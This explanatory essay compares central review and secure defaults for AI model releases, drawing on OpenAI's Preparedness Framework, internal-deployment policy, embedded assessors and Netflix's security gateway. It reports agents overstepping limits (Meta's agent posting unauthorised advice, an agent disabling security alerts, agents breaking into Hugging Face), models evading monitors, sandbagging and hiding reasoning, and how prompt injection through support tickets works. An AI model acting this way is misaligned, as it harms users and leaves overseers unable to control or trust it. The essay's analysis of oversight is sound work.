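# How AI developers organise safety review of model releases and internal tools

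## What AI developers review, and two ways to organise it

Companies that build AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, constantly train new models, adjust the ones already in use, and connect models to the software their own staff use. Some of these changes can hurt people, so a developer must decide which ones to review beforehand and how closely. One way to organise this is central review, in which a designated group outside the team that built the change examines it before it goes ahead. The other is secure defaults, which are safeguards built into a shared tool, library or pipeline so that teams get them without asking. A developer can use both, and then has to decide which changes need central review and which the defaults can handle.

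A release makes a model, or a new version of one, available outside the company, either to everyone or only to a few partners. Internal deployment is use by the developer's own staff and systems, and it often comes before any release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a policy statement of November 2026, adds an earlier stage, research, and sets out different precautions for each stage. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a running program or model can reach. During internal deployment, it tests their alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) and monitors them closely. After release, it also has to guard against misuse by a very large number of strangers.

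### Three changes at an imagined developer

Suppose a developer has a popular chatbot, a few thousand staff, and three changes waiting on the same Monday.

The biggest release that AI developers review is a new frontier model, meaning one near the limit of what current systems can do. It is markedly better than its predecessor at biology and at finding flaws in software. Someone could use it to carry out an attack they could not have managed alone, or the model could pursue an ordinary task by means nobody authorised. The people harmed might be patients at a hospital whose network goes down, most of whom would never have used the model.

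Another example is a change to the chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places ahead of every conversation. Users have complained that the chatbot keeps sending them to doctors and helplines, so a product manager wants to change one sentence to tell it to answer directly and leave out referrals unless the user asks for one. This is an improvement for most users, but the missing referral could matter a great deal for someone who is indirectly describing a plan to hurt himself. The edit takes a minute and doesn't change the model itself.

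A prompt change can harm users even when the developer has a review process for such changes. In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, gave users answers that included theories about "white genocide" in South Africa. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported that the company blamed an unauthorised modification. According to the statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, the modification directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it had circumvented xAI's existing review process for prompt changes. An expert quoted by Newsday worried about how easily the people in charge of such a system can distort the truth when users take its answers as neutral. xAI responded by publishing its prompts and promising further checks on employees who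 edit them.

The third change is a tool integration, a connection that lets an agent read from or act on another system. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools. The support team wants an internal agent to read customers' tickets and post a summary of the urgent ones in staff chat. This could expose private information, because tickets contain names, addresses and occasionally passwords, and the chat channel may have far more readers than the ticket system. Anyone can write a ticket, so a stranger could also submit one whose text reads like a command, and the agent might follow it. This is called prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. Customers could be harmed if their details leak, and staff could be harmed if they act on what the agent posts.

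An incident at Meta in March 2026 shows that the last possibility does not require an attacker. NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data* reports that an employee asked a technical question on an internal forum and a colleague had an internal agent analyse it. The agent posted its answer to the forum without the colleague's permission. The answer was wrong, and when an employee followed it, sensitive company and user data became accessible to unauthorised engineers for about two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. Its spokesperson replied that nobody had mishandled user data, that the agent had only answered a question, and that an engineer who made other checks would have avoided the problem. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* quotes Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, as saying that the agent needed no privileged access,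 only a person who trusted it. Meta's description of the mechanism is fair, but it makes the case difficult for a reviewer, who could have found little to object to by looking only at the agent's permissions.

It makes sense to consider a one-line edit and a chat connection alongside a frontier model because a model's abilities are not fixed when training ends. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a survey of where established risk practice fits AI badly, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that what these systems can do depends on context, prompting, tool integrations and the other systems around them. They add that most organisations do not list possible misuses systematically. If they are right, a careful examination of a new model in January gives the developer only part of the information it needs about a prompt change in March.

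### Safety review and security review

Safety review asks what a model may do, or help people do. Security review asks what an attacker, or a misbehaving agent, may reach.

Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes the usual way to review a new model's safety. Evaluators give the model prompts that ask for things such as dangerous instructions or abusive content, and check whether it refuses, offers a safer alternative or helps. Specialists then try to get past the refusals with role-play, misleading instructions and repeated questioning. The main weakness of single-question tests, according to Kumari, is that a model may respond well at first and then supply the harmful information once a user has gradually shifted the context. A security reviewer would check different things about the same model, starting with who can copy its weights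 (the numbers that training produces, and in effect the model itself) and what the machines that run it can connect to.

A company can easily keep these two lists apart for a chatbot that only produces text. Agents make that difficult, because an agent's behaviour determines what it reaches. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a small example from the company's internal use. A user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to cover monitoring notifications as well and disabled security alerts. No intruder was involved. A safety reviewer would probably call this a misread instruction, while a security reviewer would ask why the agent was able to disable the alerts. Both would be right, but each could easily assume that the other was dealing with the problem.

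Prompt injection crosses the same line from the opposite side, since an outsider's text changes how the agent behaves. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares it with an older attack on databases, in which text typed into a form runs as a command. Engineers can reliably prevent the older attack by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately. No equivalent fix exists for language models, because they do not inherently distinguish instructions from data. Developers can try to detect injected text, train models to prioritise real instructions, or mark which passages are data, but these methods all add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. The NCSC therefore prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a system that an outsider can trick into using its authority on the outsider's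 behalf.

The Record quotes the same NCSC guidance as calling prompt injection a residual risk, meaning one that remains after safeguards and review, and that no product can fully remove. A reviewer of the ticket agent therefore can't get an honest assurance that prompt injection has been stopped. It is more useful to ask what the agent could do if an injection succeeded, which depends on which tickets it can read and where it can post. This is a security question that arises only because of how the model behaves.

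### Why review cannot wait for release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, written in January 2025 by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argues that safety tests just before release come too late for dangers that arise earlier. Crash tests before sale suit cars because the main danger is to the buyer, but a powerful AI model can endanger outsiders while it is still on the company's own machines. A thief may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or the model may pursue an unintended goal and sabotage research or copy its own weights elsewhere. METR regards tests before release as likely still necessary, but asks developers, at a minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use as well.

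*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives further reasons to review models early. Internal models, and the staff who use them, often have access to training infrastructure, security controls and private code. Outsiders see little of these models, which are also usually stronger than anything the public can use. For example, OpenAI had GPT-4 for roughly six months before launching it, and Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at least six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. The internal period seems to have become shorter since GPT-4, though developers often do not publish its length.

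Some internal models are never meant for release. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) lists several kinds, including models that monitor other models, "helpful-only" versions without the usual safeguards, and "model organisms", which researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour. A company that reviews models only at release will not review these.

OpenAI's own account also supports this concern. The Chinese technology site ITHome, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, summarises the November statement's section on internal deployment as saying that staff can give a model access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, which raises the risk. OpenAI also temporarily withdrew an unreleased model from internal use after it misbehaved, which thezvi discusses at length in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*.

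Rules for internal deployment are recent and fairly loose. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025) found that governance of internal deployment "appears absent". California's SB 53 now requires large developers to consider whether their safeguards are adequate when they decide to use a frontier model extensively inside the company, and New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same text. Delaney and colleagues note that both laws hold a company to the plan it writes for itself but set no minimum for what the plan must contain. Outsiders also cannot easily judge the plans because, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), there is no standard procedure for reporting on internally deployed models.

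*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a LessWrong post by annawang (2026), proposes a stricter rule. Developers would have to wait a fixed period before using a substantially more capable model internally for anything except safety testing. The wait might be ten days at first and up to ninety later, with an exemption for emergencies. This would give reviewers time that nobody could negotiate away, but it would also keep a developer's best model from its engineers for up to ninety days. Very few companies would accept such a delay for a prompt change.

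### Judgement in each case, or one decision for many

Central review and secure defaults are both answers to the same shortage. There are more changes than there are people competent to judge them.

OpenAI uses central review for its most capable models. Its *Preparedness Framework* ties safeguards to thresholds of dangerous capability. Under this framework, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. Company leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document that relates its practices to new laws, still describes the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation.

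The argument for central review starts from the fact that nobody can test a model in every situation it will meet. OpenAI makes this point in its account of measuring alignment, and says it decides on deployment by combining test scores with observations from training and internal use, controlled experiments and adversarial testing. Somebody has to weigh this evidence because it can't be added up into a single number, and evidence that settled the matter for one generation of models may not settle it for the next. A reviewer can notice when the question has changed in ways that the writer of a fixed rule didn't foresee. The reviewer also sits outside the team that built the change, whose members want to ship it and have usually grown used to its oddities. On this view, a developer that gives up central review loses the one point at which a person with no stake in the launch can stop it.

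The case for secure defaults comes mostly from ordinary software companies, Netflix above all. Under the principle of least privilege, for example, a program should have only the permissions it needs, and companies traditionally had security staff review those permissions by hand. Travis McPeak, a security engineer at Netflix, argued that working out the right permissions by hand in advance becomes impractical as software grows more complex and teams change it faster. Netflix's security staff called their alternative a paved road. The editor's note to Jason Chan's *Security for High Velocity Engineering* credits the term to Chan, who was Netflix's head of information security for many years. tl;dr sec, a security newsletter, describes the paved road as a set of libraries, tools and self-service applications. The standard login library, for instance, resists attack but is also easy to use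 and debug, so teams have their own reasons to adopt it. Chan said in Snyk's *Developer Empathy With Jason Chan* that Netflix wanted developers to opt into systems that had already solved the problem, rather than become security experts themselves.

Besides saving time, a secure default protects changes that never reach a reviewer, including those made by a team that did not know it had a problem or by an employee in a hurry. It also keeps working after the day of approval, when a reviewer has moved on to something else. Because so many teams depend on it, a company can justify putting its best people on one default for months, which it could never do for each change the default will cover. Changes that meet conditions set in advance can then take a self-service path, which means they go ahead without a human reviewer. A team that needs to depart from the default asks for an exception, which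 is a recorded permission to do so.

Much of the disagreement is about how closely the next change will resemble those the company already understands. Passwords and logins are much the same from one product to another, so Netflix could solve them once. It is less clear that model behaviour is as consistent, and the NCSC's warning suggests that a platform team could not build a lasting fix into a library without further work, at least for prompt injection. A mistake in a default also affects everyone who relies on it. However, a review board that sees four hundred prompt changes a month will review most of them badly.

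The three changes on that Monday call for different kinds of review. New frontier models are few, and each can affect the whole public, so a long examination by people takes relatively little work per person protected. The ticket agent could use a default that strips out personal details and confines its posts to one small channel, though a default can't determine whether the support team needs the agent at all. The prompt change is the hardest to match to a kind of review. A pipeline could run every edit against a fixed set of test conversations, which would catch the lost referral if the set included a user who never says outright what he is planning. A human reviewer might think of such a user, or might see one harmless-looking sentence about referrals and quickly approve the edit.

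## Central review of a model release

OpenAI has published its process for reviewing new frontier models, the *Preparedness Framework*, and used it to review GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026. Astra was the first model the company placed at the framework's highest level of danger, so the case tests parts of the process that had not been used before. The published rules date from April 2025. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would extend them, and its handling of Astra already went beyond them in places.

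### Which releases the review covers

OpenAI limits the framework to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. To be tracked, a capability must be measurable and could plausibly lead to severe harm. The harm must also go beyond what the same people could have done with the tools of 2021, and be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

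In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of capabilities it measures at every release, because the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. It now deals with persuasion through usage policies and investigations of misuse. It also moved nuclear and radiological risks, which did not meet its conditions for the first list, to a second list of capabilities that it studies but does not measure every time.

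The review covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and any agent that substantially extends what AI systems can do, even if only staff will use it. It also covers significant changes to how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights or letting customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). In general, a release needs review if it has a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that no earlier report on safeguards has dealt with. Minor variants of an approved model ordinarily need no additional safety measures. In doubtful cases the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the review applies.

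A review like this would almost certainly not cover the prompt edit at the imagined developer. The edit could contribute to one person's death, but the framework covers only far more severe harms. The flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025 would almost certainly fall outside the review too. OpenAI has other safeguards for lesser harms, and a senior group that examined every change for every kind of harm would have no time for other work. Still, the company's most thorough review covers only a narrow range of possible harms.

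### The High and Critical thresholds

For each tracked capability, OpenAI writes a threat model that describes how the capability could lead to harm, and the Safety Advisory Group approves it. OpenAI derives two thresholds from each threat model. An AI model reaches the High threshold if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and the Critical threshold if it opens a new route with no ready precedent.

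| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates entire attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
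| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, which OpenAI would infer from a superhuman research agent or from several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace |

A model that reaches the High threshold in any of the three capabilities needs strong security controls, which protect its weights among other things. A model that is High in biology or cybersecurity also needs safeguards against misuse before public release. For cybersecurity, OpenAI adds safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use, because a model that can break through technical barriers might also break through the sandboxes and monitoring that the company relies on to control every other risk.

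A model that reaches the Critical threshold needs sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards, so the framework required it to halt further development of any Critical model until it did.

The safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI says a team could argue this by showing, for example, that the model reliably refuses dangerous requests, that monitoring would catch a malicious user in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. It also suggests evidence for each argument, such as how much effort expert testers need to get past a refusal, but it sets no pass mark. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary on the 2025 text, calls the High standard "super vague" and says it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough. This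 reading of the text seems right to me, though a numerical standard would not necessarily be better.

The vagueness lets the Safety Advisory Group weigh evidence that nobody foresaw, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the group judged well.

### From test scores to a recommendation

OpenAI first runs every model in scope through what it calls scalable evaluations. These automated tests measure a proxy for the dangerous capability, and reaching a score set in advance suggests that the model may have crossed a threshold. OpenAI says it automates this step because of the pace of its releases, since better reasoning methods now let it improve models with less new training.

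Evaluators try to find out what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so they use the most powerful settings, the best supporting software they have, and a version of the model that rarely refuses. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding new ways to get more out of a model after its release.

Deep dives are slower and more expensive than automated evaluations. They are meant to check whether the automated scores mean what they appear to mean. They can include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies, assessments by outside organisations and anything else the Safety Advisory Group asks for.

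Astra illustrates why a developer might need both benchmarks and expert tests. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on a public benchmark for exploiting known software flaws. The company worried about contamination, meaning that the test material may have been in the model's training data, so it built a new benchmark from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it against a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found more unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks. The perfect score would have been weak evidence by itself. The expert tests matter more because they closely match the wording of the Critical threshold.

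The staff who run the evaluations compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a deep dive. If the model has crossed one, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which sets out the ways severe harm could happen in this release, which safeguards address each one, how well they work, and what risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose something else, such as a release to fewer people.

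OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards, because teams can reuse safeguards the company has already tested. This connects central review to secure defaults. Once the group accepts a monitoring system for one model, later Safeguards Reports can rely on it, and reviewers can spend their time on what is new. However, any mistake in the first review also carries over to later ones.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers, including automated classifiers that look for misuse, would have to catch the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI also gave both models extremely difficult tasks in a simulated environment where cheating was possible. Without the usual safeguards, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of the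 tests.

These results are encouraging, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports a finding that makes such results harder to trust. Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. It succeeded when evaluators told it to underperform on tests without being noticed, and it sometimes evaded the company's monitors when they asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage. OpenAI stresses that the model did these things largely under instruction, and that it breaks security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall. However, the Safety Advisory Group works from reports that depend on tests in which the model shows what it can do. If a model deliberately underperforms, the framework requires finding a test that overcomes this or else assuming that the model is as capable as a cautious estimate would suggest.

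### Who decides, and who can overrule

Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group only advises. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes every final decision, including whether to release a model and whether to accept the residual risk. The framework states explicitly that leadership can also decide without the group's participation, to make clear that the group cannot block a release by delaying its advice.

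Leadership appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership may then reappoint them. The chair makes any final decision the group needs. The board's Safety and Security Committee is above the chief executive and can review decisions and demand reports. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course of action.

There is a reasonable case for this arrangement, since one identifiable person answers for the decision and can weigh considerations that a specialist group might miss. An advisory group with a veto might also come under more pressure to find a model safe, because its opinion would be the only obstacle to a launch. However, the chief executive has to raise money and keep up with competitors, which gives him a strong reason to release. He also decides whether to reappoint the group's members, so a member who has opposed two launches in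 a year may worry about not being reappointed.

OpenAI has some safeguards against leadership quietly overriding the group's recommendation. It records the group's decisions and reasoning, lets employees request a summary of the test results and the recommendation (with limits for highly sensitive information), and lets any employee report a suspected violation. For major releases, it promises to publish its test results and its reasons for going ahead. It does not promise to publish the group's recommendation, so the public might never learn that leadership had rejected it.

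Another provision allows OpenAI to weaken the safeguards it requires if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, on the reasoning that the danger is already in the world. OpenAI would have to confirm the situation rigorously, acknowledge the change publicly, find that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The last condition stops a company from matching the worst behaviour in the industry, but companies that each stayed slightly ahead of the least careful one could still end up with rather weak safeguards.

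### A written justification, and when it stops holding

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet new legal duties. It serves as the framework for managing catastrophic risk that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish. It is also the public summary of the safety framework that OpenAI maintains under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the EU AI Act. Both regimes also involve a report on each covered model.

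The document uses a much lower bar for harm than the *Preparedness Framework*. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. It also adds two categories, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It is unclear how much the lower bar matters for cybersecurity and biology, because the upper two risk tiers for those subjects repeat the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. For manipulation, OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on testing before it.

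The most useful addition is a written justification. When OpenAI finds a model's risks acceptable, it must document why, including the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold. Suppose a developer approves a new model partly because only vetted security firms can use its strongest cyber abilities. The justification should record that assumption, so that a later plan to open those abilities to everyone would bring the model back for review. Without the record, the people planning the change might see only that the company had approved the model.

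OpenAI's examples of events that could undermine a justification include further training that changes the model's abilities, new integrations that increase the risk, and a serious incident. For models subject to the EU AI Act, OpenAI would then reassess the risks and update its report as appropriate. It also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It can skip the update if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code, or if a more capable model is due within a month. A company that releases models frequently could often rely on that last exemption.

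An approval does not expire automatically when one of its conditions stops holding. Someone has to notice the change and start a new assessment, and the person most likely to notice may never have read the justification for the approval. For example, a support team that connects an agent to its ticket system is unlikely to know what the reviewers assumed about the model's access six months earlier. OpenAI provides for lighter evaluations when it has reason to think a model's risk has changed, which would help if the people who decide on evaluations heard about the change.

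### One model released, another held back

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. By 18 August, OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold, as part of a wider change to how it controls training. In a single announcement on 1 September, it designated Astra as Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient. It began the release two days later.

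The 2025 framework had left the standard for Critical safeguards to be specified later. OpenAI now said that Astra's safeguards had to stop malicious users from carrying out the attacks in the Critical definition, and to detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. The company seems to have settled what the Critical level required, and decided that Astra met it, within the same few weeks. This does not necessarily mean that it chose a convenient standard. Nobody could have written very detailed requirements in 2025 for a model that did not yet exist, and OpenAI did delay parts of Astra's development while it strengthened the safeguards. But a standard constrains a company less if the company writes it after the model is finished.

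In late September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was shelving the public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. The decision followed internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI said in November that it was holding back models like GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

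This is good evidence that safety findings can stop a launch at OpenAI, even one already planned for a particular month. It is weaker evidence of the Safety Advisory Group's influence. The result would be the same whether the chief executive followed the group's advice or independently decided to hold the model back, and the difference matters only when they disagree. The decision also came when the Hugging Face incident had drawn much attention to the company, which would make a risky launch unusually damaging. A stronger test would be a launch that the group opposed when the company was drawing less attention and a competitor was about to release a similar model.

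OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before its release. It says it may review these decisions with the Safety Advisory Group, which is a looser commitment than requiring the group's recommendation each time. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says it is still working towards cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

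### How independent the reviewers are

The Safety Advisory Group is separate from the team that built the model but belongs to the company that wants to sell it. Its independence therefore depends partly on the people who supply its evidence and partly on the board that oversees the result, and critics have questioned both.

*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a dispute about whether OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team the month before, but OpenAI said that the team remained. Both accounts could be partly true if some of the staff moved elsewhere while the team kept its name, but the public evidence does not settle the question. Whichever account is right, an advisory group is less independent if the people who test a model answer to the managers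 who are trying to launch it, because pressure from those managers can affect the evidence before the group sees it.

The criticism of the board comes from Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's restructuring. The board committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that kept control over safety decisions when the company restructured. State attorneys general secured commitments to that effect. The campaign argues that those commitments cover decisions such as how quickly to resume training after an incident, and it sees early warning signs that the nonprofit is exercising too little oversight. Much of a board committee's work is private, so an outside group may mistake quiet oversight for no oversight, but the public has little evidence of oversight if the committee never visibly reverses a decision.

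Outside reviewers are another possible source of independence. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI uses them when it thinks a release warrants it and suitable ones are available. The Safety Advisory Group, which advises on releases, may also ask for independent expert opinions. METR (2025) describes one outside review. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI tested whether a malicious user could train it further until it crossed a danger threshold. METR examined the methods and made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and the Safety Advisory Group. But OpenAI deliberately kept the review's scope narrow, METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's public account.

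Outsiders can also compare the companies' published frameworks, which have borrowed a good deal from one another. METR first proposed the kind of policy on which OpenAI draws, OpenAI's two reports parallel a practice in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Meta's framework influenced the criteria for tracked capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) systematically scores the frameworks that twelve companies published after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and how it governs the whole process. Such a study can show that a company has promised very little, which is useful now that laws refer to these documents, but it cannot show whether a company with a good framework follows it during a difficult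 launch.

### Assessors inside the company

An outsider needs to see the company at work to find that out. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

OpenAI had already tried something similar on a small scale. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers could see code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI had them accompanied on site and kept their devices on the premises. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page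 report, and a broad summary was made public. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

The pilot supports the case for access, since two visitors found problems in three weeks that the company had apparently missed. It also shows how much readers have to take on trust when the company controls what the visitors publish. According to CNA, AI companies worry that evaluators could take confidential information to competitors.

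On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their assignments. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in its alignment tests. Depending on the assignment, the organisations can see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

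Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that the Apollo team will have six people and four months. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This is an improvement for readers, who will be able to tell whether Apollo found no problem or was unable to look.

Critics mainly object that this programme falls short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches its team. None of the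 assessors can read the company's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. Von Arx thinks talking to staff is important because it reveals what an outsider has failed to ask about.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, takes a more mixed view. He welcomes the programme, considers the four organisations credible, and credits OpenAI for acting when nobody was forcing it to. But he says the programme does not meet Altman's commitment, and notes that OpenAI's announcement cited a different one, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under that voluntary agreement, also from September, the company accepted independent assessments of its safety controls. ITPro instead attributes the programme to political pressure. California's attorney general had just sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control.

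In a statement to the American broadcaster NPR, quoted by Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. The point about standards is fair, since an arrangement with so few precedents will probably start cautiously. Assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list, or ask the company for a statement about something they have learned informally. But because the company approves each new conversation, this process is least useful for the ones it would prefer not to happen.

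As ITPro describes them, all four assignments concern the models and the technical safeguards. None covers how the Safety Advisory Group reaches a recommendation or how often leadership accepts it, and wider access would not fill that gap.

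## Secure defaults in ordinary software companies

Companies release few enough frontier models that they can spend weeks reviewing each one. Ordinary software changes much more often, and some companies stopped reviewing every change long ago. Chan, Netflix's former head of information security, left VMware in 2011 and within a week was working at Netflix, which was already releasing code dozens of times a day. VMware's online services had one release a month, and each release took 12 to 18 hours of downtime, with 50 or 60 people in a room following a document of more than 100 pages.

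Chan had learned security in the style of Microsoft, where Bill Gates made it the top priority in 2002 after years of worms and viruses. In that style, a team stopped for a design review or a penetration test (an authorised attack to find weaknesses) and waited for the result before continuing. Chan calls these checks gates. In a 2013 talk he proposed guardrails instead, which keep a car on the road without stopping it. His security team would build good solutions to common problems, make them easy to use, and monitor whether teams used them.

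These solutions made up the paved road. Chan describes its width, meaning how many problems it covers, and its smoothness, meaning how easy each solution is to adopt. A wiki page with instructions is fairly rough, while a safeguard already switched on when a team starts a project is as smooth as possible. Chan insists that the road must be optional because teams need room to try other things, but Google made its best-documented default compulsory.

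### An application behind a shared gateway

Suppose a film studio wants a web application for crews to submit expenses. Without shared tools, its engineers would have to build the login, set up encryption and decide what to log. A security reviewer would have to examine all of this, and look again whenever it changed.

The company could instead put the application behind a shared gateway, which handles every request before the application sees it:

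1. A crew member's browser opens an encrypted connection to the gateway, which refuses unencrypted ones.
2. The gateway checks whether she has signed in and, if not, sends her to the company's login page.
3. It records who made the request and when.
4. It passes the request to the application, together with her verified identity. The application accepts requests only from the gateway.

When a shared framework handles login checks, engineers don't write them for each page and so can't forget one. *Secure by Design at Google* (Kern, 2024) explains how this also reduces the reviewer's work. If each part of an application checks logins for itself, someone has to read every part again at every release, because one omission can expose data. With a shared framework, a reviewer can examine the framework once and afterwards look only at changes to it. The guarantee that logins are checked then holds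 for every application built on the framework. Kern calls this kind of guarantee an invariant, meaning a property that holds whatever a user or an attacker does.

The reviewer of the expenses application can therefore skip password storage, encryption settings and basic logging. She should still check that all traffic goes through the gateway, since a forgotten test address could bypass it. She should then check permissions, because the gateway identifies crew members but doesn't determine whether they should be able to see the director's hotel bills or approve their own claims. A framework like the one Kern describes can enforce such rules, and they are easier to review in one place than scattered through the code, but somebody still has to decide what they should be. The reviewer might also ask whether the application needs to store bank details at all, which the people who built the gateway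 could not have known.

### Netflix's ten minutes

Netflix built a gateway of this kind, called Wall-E, for the software its film and television studio uses. According to *Productizing Security For Leverage and Scale* (Thomas, 2022), a Netflix engineer's slides, the company wanted to streamline its security processes and improve security overall. Developers faced too many requirements, and checklists made this worse, while a very strong login reduced the risk of a whole application at once.

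Netflix's security team worked with its cloud gateway team to build login into the gateway. Netflix described the project in a 2021 article, and tl;dr sec's *Securing Netflix at Scale, AWS PrivEsc Playground, Career Advice* quotes several passages from it. If a company can do only one thing to protect many applications, Netflix recommends an excellent login, preferably as part of the architecture. It also strongly prefers a single paved road to several roughly acceptable ones.

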